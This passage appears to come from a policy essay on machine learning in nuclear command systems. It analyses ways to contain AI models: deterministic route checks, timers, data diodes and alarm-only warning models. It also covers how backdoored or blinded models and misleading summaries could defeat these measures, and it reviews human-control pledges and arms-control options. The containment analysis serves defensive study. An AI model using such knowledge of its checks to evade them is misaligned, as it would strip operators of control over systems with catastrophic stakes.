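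1. The model only recommends. It has no connection to the transmitters, never handles launch codes and can return nothing except the name of a route.
2. A small deterministic program, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input, looks the route up on an approved list and rejects anything else.
3. The program checks the codes on the order and confirms that the text has not changed.
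4. The program sends the order and starts a timer. If the crews have not acknowledged the order within ten seconds, it clears other traffic and sends the order over every route, whatever the model recommends.

If the model picks a dead link, the order leaves on the working routes ten seconds late. As long as the deadline allows for that, the model cannot break the launch requirement, and because it has no codes it cannot cause an unauthorised launch either. The program, the list and the timer join the TCB in place of the model, and people can analyse all three completely, as Anderson demanded of a reference monitor. The checks in steps 2 and 3 can only block things, so the launch requirement depends on the timer and the spare routes.

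The design doesn't suit every case. A submerged submarine may be unable to acknowledge an order without giving away its position, so the program would have to use every route from the start, and the model would have nothing left to decide.

Engineers can also contain a model with hardware. Pravda.Ru describes proposals to physically separate launch systems from networks that run AI, and to pass intelligence to command centres only through "data diodes", which let data travel in one direction. An intruder on the intelligence side could still send data in but would get nothing back, which would make it much harder to control the command centre covertly. But the diode would not stop false information, such as a false warning.

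For a model that looks for intruders, the diode should carry data out of the command network. The model would receive a copy of the traffic and have no route back, so it could raise an alarm but not disconnect anything. If engineers allowed it to disconnect suspicious equipment, it would be in the TCB for launch, because it might cut off a headquarters that was about to send a launch order. Even if the model could only raise alarms, a false alarm could unsettle leaders in a crisis.

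### Containing a warning model

A timer works for launch orders because the sender knows an order exists and can react when no acknowledgement comes. It does not work for warnings, because nobody knows when one is missing. If a model discards the signs of a real attack, the program that checks its output receives nothing, just as it would if there were no attack.

Operators could test the model by feeding it recordings of launches at random times. This would reveal a model that had stopped working, but not one that missed only a certain type of missile or had a backdoor. Operators would also be putting imitation attacks into a live warning system, which is roughly what caused NORAD's false alarm in 1979.

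How much a warning model can damage detection depends on how engineers connect it. In an example with invented numbers, a rule-based program misses 5 per cent of attacks. A model could replace the program, filter its alarms or add alarms of its own. If the model replaces the program, it misses 1 per cent of attacks. If it filters the program's alarms, it wrongly discards 1 per cent of the true ones, which raises the share of attacks missed to about 6 per cent. If it adds its own alarms, it catches four-fifths of the attacks the program misses, which lowers the share to 1 per cent.

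| How the state uses the model | Attacks missed normally | Attacks missed if an adversary has blinded the model | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5% | 5% | As before |
| Replaces the program | 1% | 100% | Depends on the model |
| Filters the program's alarms | 6% | 100% | Fewer |
| Adds alarms to the program's | 1% | 5% | More |

If the model can only add alarms, an adversary who blinds it returns the state to the 5 per cent it had before. The model therefore helps against ordinary errors and leaves the state no worse off against an adversary who has defeated it. The state should not rely on the improved figure when judging how well it could detect a determined enemy's attack.

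The tradeoff is more false alarms, so the model becomes part of the TCB for the no-false-launch requirement. To keep a false alarm from causing a launch, officers need confirmation from sensors that do not rely on the model, such as radars whose data goes through separate rule-based software.

The arrangement can also decay without any change to the wiring. Suppose the model performs well for ten years. Officers get used to waiting for its output, and a budget office notices that the old program rarely catches anything the model misses. If the state then stops paying to update the program, the program may miss far more than 5 per cent of attacks by the time anyone needs it, and the model will have replaced it in practice.

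Language models that summarise intelligence are harder still to contain. A deterministic program can check that every sentence a summary quotes appears in the original report, but not whether the summary leaves out the one sentence that matters. If a misleading summary convinces the president that an attack is under way, any order the president then gives is genuine and passes every later check. Advisers could reduce the risk by having someone read the original reports without seeing the summary, but this would use up much of the time the model saved.

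### What pledges of human control cover

Governments have mostly responded to these dangers by promising that people will stay in control. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, and an official Chinese summary included the same point. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) called this the first step of its kind between the two countries. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, it had led to little more by May 2026.

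The statement rules out leaving the launch decision to a machine. It does not limit the use of models to detect missiles, filter alarms or summarise intelligence. The decision would still be a human one if a president retaliated because a model had falsely detected an attack.

American policy covers more than the decision to launch. The defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year includes a policy statement that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear ...". As Hays quotes it, the statement refers to how weapons function, how crews validate messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. This protects how an order is sent and carried out, but the statement doesn't mention sensors. Nover (2024) reported that the Biden administration also issued a national security memo in October 2024 that prohibited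 using AI to bypass existing launch protocols. A later president can replace the memo without asking Congress.

General Cotton's 2025 statement is the broadest of the American commitments. He promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" should include warning and analysis. But an officer who reads a model's output and passes it on counts as a human in the loop. At the level of deference assumed earlier, such an officer would pass on about 80 of every 100 false alarms. A stronger commitment would state what evidence the officer must see apart from the model's output, and how much time the officer has to examine it.

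The United Nations has reportedly gone further, though only in a non-binding resolution. According to Pravda.Ru, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 in December 2025, calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, and no nuclear-armed state supported it. These states reportedly objected that vague wording could restrict military development. This is a single account from a weak source, so the details of the vote are uncertain. The reported objection is still reasonable, because a phrase like "nuclear command systems" might cover only the transmission of orders, or every satellite and database that informs them.

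The leaders of China, Russia and the United States had a chance to settle some of this when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Before the meeting, the South China Morning Post reported that their officials had been discussing AI in nuclear command. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed the report and gave the aim as an agreement to control such uses. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* also relayed it, adding that the proposed rules would prevent automated decisions to use nuclear weapons and that Russia was wary of formal limits on its command systems. Both articles depend on the same newspaper, so they do not confirm each other.

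The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), which the leaders released on 19 November, does not mention AI. It repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

The table compares how each pledge would apply to a model with launch authority and to one that merely filters warnings.

| Pledge or policy | Rules out a model that launches by itself? | Rules out a model that filters warnings? |
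|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | Yes | No |
| Congress's policy statement for 2025 | Yes | Not clearly |
| Cotton's statement, 2025 | Yes | Not if a person reviews its output |
| UN resolution, as Pravda.Ru reports it | Yes | Depends on what counts as a command system |
| Three-power declaration, 2026 | No | No |

The narrower pledges still have some value because they reject automatic retaliation. Scharre and Depp call the Chinese commitment "a valuable first step" but caution that much work remains. That work has hardly begun for most of the ways machine learning could enter the TCB.

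### Threatening to retaliate for cyberattacks

A state might try to deter attacks on its command systems by threatening retaliation, as the United States did in 2018 when it raised the possibility of a nuclear response. Avin and Amadae doubt that this would work. Cyber operations resemble spying, special operations and other covert action, against which deterrence has not proved effective. The defender may fail to notice an attack, mistake it for a malfunction or blame the wrong country. Adding a trigger for nuclear use also creates another way for a false alarm to end in disaster.

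False alarms could far outnumber real cases of sabotage, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1,000 unexplained faults occur each year in the computers that support nuclear command, and that one of them is sabotage. If investigators recognise sabotage 95 per cent of the time and wrongly suspect it in 1 per cent of innocent faults, they will report about 11 cases a year, of which only about one is real. They will still have to find out which country was responsible for that one.

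A government would presumably investigate further before retaliating, and several serious failures at once would be stronger evidence than a single fault. But simultaneous failures are most likely in a crisis, when investigators have the least time. A government also cannot retaliate for an intrusion that nobody discovers.

A threat might do more to deter open sabotage. A state considering shutting down an enemy's warning system during a conventional war would have to expect the enemy to notice, and might hold back if it feared a severe response. This is a reason to warn adversaries that such an attack would be dangerous, which a state can do without promising to treat every intrusion as grounds for nuclear war.

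### Agreeing not to attack command systems

Avin and Amadae prefer mutual restraint, because a rival can still use machine learning to attack a state that keeps it out of its own systems. They want nuclear states to refrain from cyber operations against one another's nuclear weapon systems and staff, and from broad information campaigns that could influence deterrence. They also want limits on weaponizing machine learning for cyber operations in general, because techniques transfer easily between fields.

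The argument appeals to self-interest. A state that disables another's command system weakens the deterrence meant to prevent a war that would harm both. China, Russia and the United States have different interests, but none would benefit from a nuclear conflict. Agreement is expected to be easiest among allies, who have little reason to exploit one another's weaknesses.

But each rival would prefer an agreement that only the other side observed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret foothold in a rival's command network is worth 2 to a state as insurance in case of war. If the rival finds it, the state loses 20 through the collapse of the agreement and the crisis that follows. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. A capable intelligence agency might well expect its chance of being discovered to be lower than that, given how long one Pentagon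 test team went unnoticed.

Better intrusion detection would therefore help enforce an agreement as well as protect the network. If the chance of discovery rose to 30 per cent, the same foothold would have to be worth more than 6 to justify the risk. This is another argument for allowing learned models to monitor NC3, if they do find more intruders.

### Verification and spying

Arms control inspectors can count missile silos, and satellites can photograph them. Pravda.Ru notes that satellites cannot monitor software. Inspectors would need access to the computers, and no state wants to show a rival the code that runs its nuclear command. Even a thorough inspection would soon be out of date, because technicians could install a model from a disk after the inspectors left.

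A state that cannot inspect a rival has a strong incentive to spy, and might break into the rival's command network to learn whether it has automated its retaliation. But that would violate the restraint that Avin and Amadae recommend, and the rival could not easily tell whether the intruder was checking compliance or preparing sabotage. An agreement against cyber operations would therefore prohibit one of the most direct ways of checking a pledge to keep retaliation under human control.

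Negotiators could try to prohibit only sabotage and permit spying, which intelligence agencies are unlikely to give up. But the access needed for spying is often enough for sabotage, so discovering an intruder would be as alarming under such an agreement as it is now.

Physical safeguards are easier to inspect than software. If a launch circuit can close only when two people turn mechanical keys, inspectors could examine the switch and trace the wires without reading any code. But they could not rule out another circuit elsewhere, and they would learn nothing about the warning that might lead the two people to turn the keys. Verification is therefore most feasible for the part of human control that the existing pledges cover.

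The three powers' new dialogue could take up these questions, but their declaration set out no steps for managing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). CNA's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that it gave no time frame and that Vladimir Putin offered assurance that nobody would force a country to comply. Still, China and the United States had not met specifically on nuclear arms control since November 2023, and Washington ended its strategic stability talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials who meet regularly could at least agree on whom to call when one side finds an intruder.

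### Shared security and more time

Some useful measures need little or no verification. Avin and Amadae point out that the United States could lose the most if part of Russia's nuclear command system malfunctioned. It therefore benefits when its adversary's engineers follow good security practice. They propose that nuclear states share defensive methods and "provably secure digital platforms", which are computer systems mathematically proven to have certain security properties.

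Sharing methods is easier than sharing platforms. Advice on training staff or testing backups reveals little, and each state can decide how to apply it. A platform from a rival would arouse suspicion. Russian engineers might check a published proof, but they would also have to trust the hardware and the tools that turn the source code into a working program. If both countries used the same platform, a flaw that the proof doesn't cover could expose both command systems at once.

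States can also give their leaders more time to decide, which Avin and Amadae recommend as a way to protect decision procedures. Extra time helps whether a false warning comes from a learned model, a worn-out chip or an intruder, because officers can look for evidence from another source. It also weakens the case for machine learning in crisis planning, because a leader with several hours can ask analysts to read the original reports and needs a model's summary less.

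The main drawback of waiting is that the United States would have to accept that an attack might destroy its silo-based missiles before the president had decided whether to launch them, and rely on its submarines to retaliate. It could adopt this policy without a treaty. Russia could not be sure that a president would follow it in a crisis, but the president would be less likely to act on a false warning whether or not Russia believed in the policy.
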